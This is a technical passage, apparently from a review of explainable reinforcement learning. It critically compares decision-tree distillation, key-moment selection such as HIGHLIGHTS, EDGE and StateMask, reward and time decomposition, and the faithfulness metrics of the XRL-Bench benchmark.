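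No algorithm can remove this worst case entirely. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps even if the learner can query the expert as it goes. Continuous actions can make this worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which an error grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a limit.

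### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which also uses the original policy's Q-values. Before fitting each tree, it resamples the collected states, drawing each with a probability proportional to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

A state's weight is how much return the agent would lose by taking the worst action there and then following the original policy again. Suppose the lander always takes the action with the highest Q-value. When the craft is low and falling fast, the Q-values are 80, 60, 40 and 20, so the weight is 80 − 20 = 60. High above the pad they might be 75, 74, 74 and 73, which gives a weight of 2. The low state then appears thirty times as often in the training data, and CART uses more of its splits to get such states right.

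Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that a surrogate can agree with a policy almost everywhere and still perform badly. The best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a large prize, while a slightly smaller prize sits at the far right. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. One that always goes right earns nearly the full return, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere.

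In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as the original DQN did. The smallest DAgger tree to do so had 7,967 nodes. To average 20 points instead of 21, the VIPER tree needed 127 nodes and the DAgger tree 3,459.

The weight is crude because it measures the loss from the worst action, even if the tree's actual mistake is mild. In the low state, choosing the left thruster would lose only 20, but VIPER still gives the state a weight of 60. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses the agent's value function to score how much worse the surrogate's own actions are than the agent's. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) applies a related idea based on advantages to linear surrogates.

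### Agreement, return and reasons

A surrogate can resemble a policy by choosing the same actions, earning the same return, or using the same inputs in the same way. Papers often report one or both of the first two as if they established the third.

A surrogate that agrees more often with the original policy can still earn a lower return. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues fitted three kinds of surrogate to LunarLander agents trained with different algorithms. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

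| Surrogate | PPO | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 81.8 | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| Logistic regression | 99.1 | 44.9 | 198.4 |
| Linear regression | −258.1 | −598.8 | −1,471.0 |

For the DQN agent, the tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but the tree achieved only 46% of the policy's return, while logistic regression achieved 198%. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but not for explaining a policy. A surrogate that achieves twice the policy's return is plainly not behaving like it, so 198% is as much a failure of explanation as 46%.

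Neither measure shows whether the tree picks actions for the same reasons as the policy. For the lander that reacts to sideways speed and ignores tilt, a split on tilt separates the recorded actions almost as well as a split on speed, so a little noise in the data could make CART choose tilt. The resulting tree could match nearly every action and earn the same return while wrongly attributing every sideways correction to tilt.

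VIPER's Pong tree may be a real example. The DQN took images as input, but the tree received only the ball's position and speed and the movements of the agent's own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues later found that DQN agents trained on Pong depend heavily on the *opponent's* paddle. If VIPER's DQN did too, the tree achieved a perfect score without access to one of the network's main inputs, and no one could have discovered the network's reliance on that input by reading the tree.

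A better test would apply the same change to both models' inputs. An engineer could alter tilt while holding speed fixed and compare how each model's action changes, or hide tilt from both for whole flights and compare how much return each loses. Bastani and colleagues ran no such test, but their main aim was to prove properties of the tree, and those proofs don't depend on how the network chooses its actions.

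Their work on a toy version of Pong shows the difference between the two aims. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. A proof checker then found that the tree could miss the ball if it started near the edge of the screen, a case in which the original network did not fail. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree with one extra node and proved that it would never lose. That proof is very valuable if the tree replaces the network, but if the network stays in control, neither the flaw nor the proof applies to the policy in use.

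### Rules from logic programming

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) used it on agents that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. They first translated each recorded state into statements they had defined themselves, such as "a shelf ready for delivery is one cell to the north". A program called ILASP then searched for the shortest set of rules that produced the agents' actions. Under one rule, an agent goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

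Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules fit by calculating how often the rules would have produced a given action when an agent chose it. For the whole rule set, this "activation rate" rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules fail to account for most of what the agents do. They also say that the overall rate can be calculated by adding up the rates for the separate actions. In that case, the rules cover the average action even less.

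False alarms don't lower the activation rate either. A rule that always predicted "go forward" would score 100% for that action, however often the agent did something else.

The rules worked best for loading a shelf. No other action can replace loading, whereas an agent can turn right by turning left three times. The loading rules also held up fairly well in larger warehouses, where the activation rate generally fell. They are therefore more trustworthy than the rule set as a whole.

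Veronese and colleagues also measured how much each feature matters, by counting how often it appears in the rules and by scrambling its values and recalculating the activation rate. Both methods show which features the rules depend on. The network never acts on the scrambled values, so it might depend on something else, including something the researchers defined no statement for.

### Policies derived from Shapley values

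In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) tried to turn Shapley values into a readable policy. Their method, later named SILVER, calculates the Shapley values of every reading in each recorded state and groups states with similar values into as many clusters as there are actions. It then searches for states on the border between two clusters, where the policy should be close to switching between actions, and fits a linear formula to them.

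They tested it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. For a DQN agent, the method produced

f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and a dot marks a speed. The cart moves left if f is positive and right otherwise, so it moves towards the side the pole is leaning to. This formula and those for two other agents all earned the maximum return of 500 over ten episodes. However, a high return on CartPole is weak evidence of a faithful copy, because very simple policies can balance the pole. In Bastani and colleagues' version of the task, a tree with a single split earned a perfect return.

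The results on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, are harder to accept. Li and colleagues report that the formulas derived from PPO and A2C agents did better than the agents themselves. The PPO formula is

f = 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3

In the standard game, x stays between −1.2 and 0.6 and ẋ between −0.07 and 0.07, so f is always negative and the car would always push right, which can't get it up the hill. The printed A2C formula has the same problem. The inputs may have been rescaled or the coefficients misprinted, but the printed formulas can't explain the reported returns.

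SILVER also works with only two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends it to Atari games. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters, and a state can lie near several clusters at once. The extended method labels each border state with the action the policy takes there, instead of inferring the action from the clusters. Its November 2026 successor, *ReShap*, abandons the border states and fits its surrogates to every recorded state. It still calculates Shapley values to describe the policy, but no longer uses them to build the surrogate.

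### When the copy is too large to read

An ordinary decision tree compares one reading at a time with a threshold. If the policy's behaviour changes along a diagonal, such as where speed plus tilt exceeds some value, the tree must approximate that line with a staircase of small splits. Continuous actions also add leaves, because each leaf normally gives one fixed action and a smoothly varying throttle needs many of them. For the HalfCheetah robot, VIPER's tree earned a reward of 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes.

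Distilling a policy with many inputs can produce a large tree even when the actions are discrete. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees to policies with 50 inputs. The trees had about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Each decision takes at most 15 or 20 comparisons, so its path through the tree can still serve as a local explanation. But as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues, people can't work through deep trees themselves to explain what the agent does.

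Some of this size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from finished trees and measures readability by the number of leaves. But a pruned tree is a different surrogate and must be tested separately. *ReShap* prints trees only three levels deep but reports agreement and returns for the full trees. For the Atari games, the trees also split on 16 unnamed features computed by a network, so a reader can't interpret a rule such as "feature 13 is above 0.81".

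Another option is to give the tree better features to split on. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) adds an "urgency" score, an angle plus a multiple of its rate of change, so that a single split can separate states along a diagonal line. This kept the tree to seven levels. But the designers chose the score, so its presence in the tree doesn't show that the network calculates anything like it.

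*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that finds the diagonal lines itself. Each split in the tree uses a weighted sum of readings, each leaf has a linear formula for every action, and neighbouring regions merge if one formula fits both. On nine control tasks, the largest being HalfCheetah, ORCAID generally matched or beat other surrogates with far fewer parameters. For Mountain Car, two rules performed as well as the original policy. Even with ORCAID, lower action error did not always mean a higher return, because small deviations added up.

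A model with few rules can still be hard to understand. One ORCAID model of Swimmer has only two regions, but the condition that separates them combines five readings, and the formula for one torque uses seven. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate readability and left a human study for future work.

They also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the original policies. They mirrored a rule, for example by reversing the sign of a joint angle, and let the mirrored rule override the policy wherever it applied. In LunarLander, this raised the return by up to 8.2%, which suggests that the policy had not fully learned a symmetry of the task. The test measures the original agent's performance, so the improvement is real even if the surrogate is a poor copy. In several tasks, a model that divided the states into only two regions was enough to find such a weakness.

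## Can key moments and reward components explain behaviour over time?

A surrogate shows which action goes with which state, but not which moments decide an episode or what the agent expects to gain from a choice. A lander's flight may last a hundred steps, and a different action would hardly have changed the result at most of those steps. Some methods therefore look for the few steps that matter. Others divide the agent's predicted return by type of reward or by when the reward is expected. Another method traces decisions to the training data.

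### Choosing clips by Q-values

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people short clips of an agent's most important moments. They score each state by

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

This matches VIPER's weight for an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the lander again scores 60 when it is low and falling fast and 2 when it is high above the pad.

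In Amir and Amir's tests, the program ran a Ms. Pac-Man agent for 50 games and kept the five states with the highest importance scores. It showed each state in a 40-step clip, with ten of the steps coming after that state. The top states are often similar, so a second version compares each new state with the most similar one already chosen and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher.

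The clips are recordings of what the agent did, but the selection can be wrong because it relies on the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent may not recognise important states. For example, if a lander never learned that boulders are dangerous, all its actions near a boulder will have similar Q-values, and the summary would leave out the flaw that the user most needs to see.

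Errors can also make unimportant states look important. Suppose four actions are equally good, but the agent's estimates of their Q-values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The true gap is 0, but the formula uses the highest and lowest estimates, so the measured gap will average about 21, or about 36 with 18 actions. The lowest Q-value may also be one of the least accurate, because a trained agent rarely tries its worst action.

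The formula gives that worst action a lot of influence even if the agent would never take it. Suppose the lander had a fifth action that shut down its engines for good, with a Q-value of 0 everywhere. Each state's importance would equal its highest Q-value, which is 80 for the low state and 75 for the high one, so the two states would score as almost equally important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when there are many actions.

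Even with perfect Q-values, dramatic moments may not be typical. If a gust tips the lander near the ground in three of 50 flights, all five clips could come from those three flights. A viewer would see how the agent handles gusts but learn little about an ordinary flight. Amir and Amir recommend telling users how likely each kind of state is, though their own summaries did not.

### Predicting the result from recorded episodes

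A large Q-gap means that the agent *expects* an action to matter. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, instead looked for the steps most closely connected with the actual result, using only recorded states, actions and rewards. Their model encodes each episode with a recurrent network. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, then turns each step t into a number, fₜ. The model predicts the final reward as

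y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

and treats the steps with the largest weights as the most important.

The main version uses the same weights for every episode, so step 70 gets the same weight whether the lander is two metres up or already on the ground. As with attention weights, reading w alone also leaves out the value it multiplies. Guo and colleagues offer ways to adapt the explanation to a single episode, but they used the constant weights in their main faithfulness test.

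A step can also predict the result without causing it. The last reading before a crash predicts the crash well, although the fatal mistake may have come twenty steps earlier. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the final steps, when the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues concluded that the agent lost because it was out of position, but EDGE's weights don't show when it made the mistake.

To test such explanations, they replay an episode up to the longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps, make the agent act at random during that run, and then let its policy finish the game. This is a closed-loop test. In the form used for StateMask, described below, the score is

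log(change in reward ÷ largest possible change) − log(length of run ÷ length of episode)

A higher score is better, but the formula strongly favours short stretches of steps. If randomising ten of a flight's 100 steps causes half the largest possible change, the score is log 5, or 1.6. If randomising a single step causes a tenth of the largest possible change, the score is log 10, or 2.3. A method can therefore score higher by choosing a shorter stretch, even if randomising it causes less change.

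EDGE did best on this test in all three main games. Guo and colleagues also identified 30 steps that were often critical in games the agent had won, and forced random actions at those steps in new games. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for the steps chosen by four other methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a simulated runner must get past a blocker, the drop was 35 points, compared with 29 to 34 for the other methods.

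### Learning which steps can be random

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, built random actions into the explanation itself. They train a second network, the mask, alongside a fixed agent:

1. In each state, the mask outputs 0 or 1.
2. If it outputs 0, the agent's action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random different action replaces it.
3. The game continues, and the mask learns by RL to keep the average return as close as possible to the original agent's. It can also receive a bonus for outputting 1.
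4. After training, a state's importance is the probability that the mask outputs 0 there.

The main objective is to minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|, where η is expected return. The method needs a simulator and the agent's actions, but no Q-values. In Pong, the mask kept the agent's actions when the ball was approaching its paddle and randomised them when the ball was moving away.

Unlike a Q-gap, the mask reflects the combined effect of changing many actions in a row. A single wrong burn high above the pad loses the lander one or two points, but thirty in a row might put it on a course it can't correct. The mask would then have to leave the actions at some of these steps unchanged, even though each step has a small Q-gap.

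Across ten games, masking changed the average return by 0.00% to 14.98%, with a mean of 5.17%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the mask randomised, because a mask that never intervened would change nothing. The bonus is meant to prevent this, but Cheng and colleagues set its weight to zero in five of the games, including CartPole, where the change was 0.00%.

The tests on important steps are more informative. StateMask had the highest fidelity scores in all ten games. Cheng and colleagues also compared it with EDGE, Value-max (which ranks states by their value), and LazyMDP (which uses the gap between the best and the average Q-value). The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell when it had to act randomly at the 10% of steps each method ranked highest.

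| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend (penalty shootout) | 10.5 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask ranks first in every row, tied with LazyMDP in Kick-And-Defend. The comparison somewhat favours StateMask, because its training and the test both use random actions. The comparison also lacks a control with randomly chosen steps, which matters in StarCraft II because attacks guided by any of the methods did great damage there.

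EDGE's results in You-Shall-Not-Pass differ sharply between the two papers, although Guo and Wu worked on both. The winning rate fell by 35 points in the first paper and by 2.6 in the second. In the second, it fell by only 11.7 points even when the attack covered 30% of the steps. The two attacks chose their steps differently, so a single result is a poor guide to how well a method works in general.

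Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can also miss important states when their effects cancel out. Suppose the lander normally scores 100 points. Random actions in a gust lower its score by 20, but random actions near a boulder raise it by 20, because its policy there is bad. A mask that randomises both leaves the average score at 100, so both states would look unimportant.

*RICE* (2024) trains the mask more simply, using ordinary PPO with a bonus for masking, and reports similar fidelity with much faster training. However, Cheng and colleagues found that a mask trained only to maximise the return explained badly trained agents less faithfully than StateMask did. One likely reason is that such a mask learns to replace the agent's mistakes and so marks them as unimportant.

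### Splitting the return by type of reward

Knowing that a step was important doesn't reveal what was at stake. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows this by dividing the reward into meaningful parts. As Milani and colleagues describe it, the designer splits the reward before training, and the Q-value splits in the same way:

R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a)  and  Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

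where c is a type of reward. Suppose the lander has to choose between its left and right thrusters. The left one is more likely to get it onto the pad but also more likely to cause a crash, while the right one may leave it hovering until time runs out.

| Component | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing bonus | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Crash penalty | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Fuel | −1 | −2 | +1 |
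| Total Q-value | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The totals show a slight preference for left, and the components show that this choice is risky. Left has both a larger expected bonus and a larger expected penalty. These cancel exactly, so the agent prefers left only because it saves fuel.

The component values add up to the total value only if they are all calculated for the same future actions. If each component were calculated for the action that maximises it, the values in this state would be 10 for landing, 0 for crashing and −1 for fuel. These add up to 9, although neither thruster has a total value above 5.

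The components can still be wrong when their sum is right. Suppose the left thruster's true values are 7, −1 and −1. The total is again 5, so the agent makes the same choice and its predicted return is correct. But the true differences are +1, −1 and +1, so the choice is hardly a gamble. An engineer who compared only the total with the actual return would miss the error. To find it, they would have to fire the left thruster from this state many times, let the policy finish each flight, and add up each type of reward separately.

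Whether the false components make a bad explanation depends on what is being explained. If the agent chooses its actions by adding up these components, they correctly show the numbers behind its choice, even though they misdescribe the flight. An engineer debugging the agent would want to see them, but they would mislead an operator deciding whether the left thruster is dangerous.

Reward decomposition is not strictly post hoc when the agent has to learn separate Q-values from the start. New networks could instead be trained to predict each type of reward that an existing, frozen policy will earn. This would leave the policy's behaviour unchanged, but the predictions would describe the consequences of its actions, not the calculation it used to choose them. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changes the agent further by learning, as part of training,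 a mask over the state for each reward component. The masks connect each type of reward to the inputs behind it.

### Splitting the return by time

Reward components show what rewards the agent expects but not when it expects them. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace the single Q-value with a list. The first N entries are the discounted rewards the agent expects at each of the next N steps, and the last entry covers all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations.

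They illustrate this with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the values are

down: 0 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81 = 3.52

up: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3.26 = 3.26

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone flies down because the coins come sooner, which the two Q-values alone don't show.

In Seaquest, the method compared firing now with doing nothing. Firing brought a reward slightly earlier, and after that the expected rewards were the same. In Breakout, a Grad-CAM map for the reward expected at the next step highlighted the ball, while one for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. An ordinary map of the Q-value would have combined the near-term and later patterns.

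Existing agents need retraining to produce such a list. Towers and colleagues started with trained DQN agents and trained new agents to imitate them, using one million recorded steps and four million new steps. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Retraining did not harm performance, but the 13% higher score in Ms. Pac-Man shows that the new agent's policy is not the same as the original's, and, as with a surrogate, the reasons for its actions may also differ.

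The new agents' Q-values came close to the originals', but this comparison checks only the totals. Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone did not produce correct entries, so they trained each entry separately. They illustrate the resulting timings with individual game frames, but a stronger test would compare predicted and actual reward timings over many games.

The list can also fail to show when later rewards arrive. The examples use 40 steps, and the agents have a discount factor of 0.99. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of the Q-value falls into the last entry, which has no timing. For a lander a hundred steps from touchdown, the whole landing bonus would be in that entry. Having each entry cover several steps extends the range but makes the timing less precise.

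### Tracing a decision to its training data

An agent may also act as it does because of particular experiences in training. Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, known as trajectories. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, describe its steps and tried to reproduce the results:

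1. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. An algorithm groups similar trajectories into clusters.
3. For each cluster, a new agent learns from all the data except that cluster.
4. To explain an action, the method looks for clusters whose removal changes it. It favours those whose removal alters the dataset as a whole the least.

This method intervenes on the training data. It can reveal a dependence that no saliency map could, but it doesn't show which inputs the original network uses. In one square of a small gridworld, the original agent moved right. After one cluster was removed, all four directions looked equally good, even though the trajectories shown from that cluster were some distance from the square.

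Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the original code only for the gridworld and rebuilt the rest. They confirmed that distant trajectories affect decisions in the gridworld. In a larger grid, the average distance between a square and the trajectories credited with its action was usually more than six steps. They did not test this in the other games.

They also tested whether removing a cluster lowers the value that the new agent predicts at the start of an episode. It did in the gridworld, Seaquest and Breakout, but not in HalfCheetah or Q*bert. These values are the agents' own predictions, so even a drop doesn't prove that an agent plays worse. Removing the same number of random trajectories as a control would show whether the particular cluster mattered or just the amount of data.

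Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that clusters represent meaningful behaviour only in the gridworld, where clusters matched patterns such as falling into lava. In Seaquest, they found one of the three reported behaviours, filling up with oxygen. They could not confirm that people can identify the responsible trajectories. These failures show that the method is hard to apply beyond small problems, but they don't refute the original results, because the team lacked important details and could train its Seaquest agents only briefly.

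In the Seaquest results, three clusters together received 35% of the attributions, although the table shows that removing them changed none of the measured actions. Unless the two figures come from different states, the method attributed decisions to clusters that did not affect them. The cluster whose removal lowered the predicted value most, from 3.57 to 2.01, received no attributions. As with SHAP scores for sensors, a cluster's importance for an action can differ from its importance for the return.

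### Old difficulties in new places

None of these methods requires making up a value for a missing sensor reading. StateMask and the EDGE test replace actions, and the simulator computes a possible next state from any legal action. But a long run of random actions can take the lander into states that never came up in the policy's training. Some of the lost return may then be due to the policy recovering poorly from those states, rather than to the original steps being important.

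Q-gaps and both kinds of decomposition usually explain the return the agent predicts, while StateMask explains the return it actually gets. SVERL's outcome scores also explain the actual return, but they credit features of one state instead of whole steps. Q-gaps alone may therefore not show why a flight crashed, because there may be no gap before a crash the agent failed to foresee.

Steps and trajectories can depend on each other, just as inputs can. If the lander can brake at either 40 metres or 20 metres, a mask can randomise one burn as long as it keeps the other, and which burn it marks as important may be arbitrary. Similarly, if two clusters of training data have the same effect on the policy, removing only one of them may change nothing.

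These methods handle effects over time better than scores for a single observation, though not equally well. A Q-gap covers one changed action and assumes that the policy resumes afterwards. StateMask follows the effects of many changed actions to the end of the episode. EDGE depends on recorded episodes, and a 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues, who also worked on StateMask, notes that such methods can't readily measure the importance of states missing from the recordings. Even a correct list of decisive steps doesn't show which sensor readings triggered the actions, so an engineer looking for a faulty sensor still has to test the inputs at those steps.

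## Do the tests agree on which explanation method is most faithful?

Researchers who propose an explanation method usually test it on their own agents with their own measures, which makes the results hard to compare. The benchmark *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) runs several attribution methods on the same agents and scores them with the same five metrics. No method came first on all five, for reasons that also apply to other tests of faithfulness.

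### Agents and methods

XRL-Bench has six environments, with one trained agent in each. In four of them the agent receives a list of readings: LunarLander (8 readings), CartPole (4), Flappy Bird (12), and Dunk City Dynasty (520), a commercial basketball game from NetEase, where Xiong and colleagues work. The agents in Breakout and Pong receive images. The basketball agent is an actor-critic, and the other five are DQNs. The methods explain states recorded while these agents played.

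Five methods cover both kinds of input. Two are the blur method and SARFA. The other three use gradients. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input b, such as all zeros, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient of the output f along the way:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between b and x

These scores add up to f(x) − f(b). GradientSHAP averages the same calculation over several baselines, and DeepSHAP is the fast version of SHAP for neural networks.

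For lists of readings, the benchmark also includes LIME and TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues propose in the same paper. TabularSHAP has three steps:

1. Record the states the agent visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train a large set of decision trees to predict the action from the state.
3. Calculate the Shapley values of the readings for these trees, using an algorithm called TreeSHAP that is fast for this type of model.

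TabularSHAP is therefore a surrogate method, and its scores describe the trees. None of the five metrics measures how often the trees choose the same action as the policy. The method's practical advantage is speed. In the basketball game, it took 0.003 seconds per state, compared with about 10 seconds for LIME and GradientSHAP.

### The five metrics

Four of the metrics measure fidelity. Each begins by ranking the inputs by their scores, and then changes the K highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones:

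- *AIM* sets the K highest-ranked inputs to zero and counts how often the policy still takes the same action. Lower is better.
- *AUM* does the same with the K lowest-ranked inputs. Higher is better.
- *PGI* adds a little random noise to the K highest-ranked inputs, giving x′, and averages |f(x) − f(x′)|. Higher is better.
- *PGU* does the same with the K lowest-ranked inputs. Lower is better.

Xiong and colleagues repeat each test for every value of K, or every tenth value for images, and report the area under the resulting curve.

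The fifth metric, relative input stability (RIS), compares the explanation E(x) with explanations of nearby states x′:

RIS = max over x′ of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The divisions by E(x) and x are done entry by entry, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. An RIS of 10 means that changing the readings by 1% can change the scores by 10%, so a lower RIS means a more stable explanation.

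The benchmark has no random ranking as a control, but its paired metrics partly substitute for one. In a random ranking, the top K and bottom K inputs are both random sets, so AIM should equal AUM on average, and PGI should equal PGU. A method with a higher AIM than AUM has done worse than chance.

### Which method wins

The table gives the best method and its score for each metric.

| Environment | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
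|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | TabularSHAP, 0.214 | TabularSHAP, 0.894 | LIME, 0.954 | LIME, 0.274 | TabularSHAP, 1.02 |
| LunarLander | TabularSHAP, 0.116 | TabularSHAP, 0.693 | LIME, 6.18 | LIME, 3.76 | DeepSHAP, 2.62 |
| CartPole | TabularSHAP, 0.134 | TabularSHAP, 0.960 | GradientSHAP, 0.655 | Integrated gradients, 0.311 | Integrated gradients, 13.7 |
| Flappy Bird | TabularSHAP, 0.331 | SARFA, 0.573 | Integrated gradients, 3.10 | TabularSHAP, 1.69 | DeepSHAP, 7.36 |
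| Breakout | DeepSHAP, 0.162 | GradientSHAP, 0.655 | Integrated gradients, 1.81 | DeepSHAP, 0.347 | Integrated gradients, 0.109 |
| Pong | DeepSHAP, 0.111 | Integrated gradients, 0.169 | GradientSHAP, 2.45 | DeepSHAP, 0.699 | DeepSHAP, 0.044 |

TabularSHAP does best on seven of the eight masking scores (AIM and AUM) for lists of readings, but on only one of the eight noise scores (PGI and PGU). LIME leads on four of the noise scores and the gradient methods on three. Some leads are negligible. For example, LIME scored 0.215 on AIM in the basketball game and TabularSHAP scored 0.214, and the paper gives no margins of error.

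For images, a gradient method scores best in every column. Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are clearly more faithful than SARFA and the blur method. This holds for most scores, but on Breakout's AIM, where lower is better, SARFA (0.253) and the blur method (0.258) did slightly better than GradientSHAP (0.260) and integrated gradients (0.292).

### Masking against noise

The full results for CartPole show how far the metrics can disagree.

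| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) | RIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
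| Blur method | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

The masking and noise tests disagree about whether TabularSHAP or LIME is more faithful. TabularSHAP does extremely well on the masking test. The agent kept its action 96% of the time when the test zeroed the readings TabularSHAP ranked lowest, and only 13% of the time when it zeroed the highest-ranked ones. But TabularSHAP does worse than chance on the noise test, because noise in the lowest-ranked readings changed the output more than noise in the highest-ranked ones. LIME has good noise scores, but its masking scores are slightly worse than chance.

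The masking and noise tests can disagree and both be right. In the CartPole formula that Li and colleagues derived from a different agent, the cart's position has a weight of −0.5 and the pole's angle a weight of −1.09. Suppose the position is 1.5 and the angle is 0.1. Setting the position to zero changes the result by 0.75, and setting the angle to zero changes it by 0.11, so the position matters more under masking. But adding 0.1 to the position changes the result by 0.05, and adding 0.1 to the angle changes it by 0.11, so the angle matters more under noise.

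An engineer needs the masking result to learn what happens if a sensor fails and reads zero, and the noise result to learn what happens if a sensor is slightly inaccurate. The noise needs to match each sensor's real errors, because adding the same noise to every reading makes the ranking depend on the units. If the angle were in degrees, its weight would be about −0.02, and the position would matter more than the angle under noise, as it does under masking.

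Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average performance on the noise metrics to the perturbations, which they say lack a solid theoretical basis. But masking, which sets a reading to zero, is also a perturbation, and usually a larger one, so the same objection would apply to the masking scores.

### Zero is also a reading

On Flappy Bird, Xiong and colleagues write that AUM was consistently higher than AIM for every method except TabularSHAP, and they treat this as a failure. Their table shows AIM higher than AUM for those methods. GradientSHAP, for example, has an AIM of 0.631 and an AUM of 0.517. Only the table's result would be a failure, because it means that zeroing the "unimportant" readings changed the agent's action more often than zeroing the "important" ones. TabularSHAP is the only method that beats chance here, with an AIM of 0.331 and an AUM of 0.566.

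In Flappy Bird, the zeros themselves also seem to disturb the agent. It normally does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so it flaps in roughly 9% of states. Even for the method with the best AUM, zeroing the lowest-ranked readings changed the action in 43% of states on average. Flaps that turned into doing nothing can account for at most 9 of those 43 percentage points, so in about a third of all states the zeros made the agent flap when it would otherwise have done nothing.

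A physical reading of zero is still a meaningful value. For the lander, a height of zero means that it is on the ground, and zero height with a high falling speed occurs only at the moment of a crash. Pong has a similar problem. AUM there is between 0.148 and 0.169 for all five methods, about what an agent choosing at random among Pong's six actions would score. For most values of K, blacking out the pixels that a method ranked lowest made the agent's choices almost unrelated to its original ones, so we can learn little from the test about which pixels the agent normally uses.

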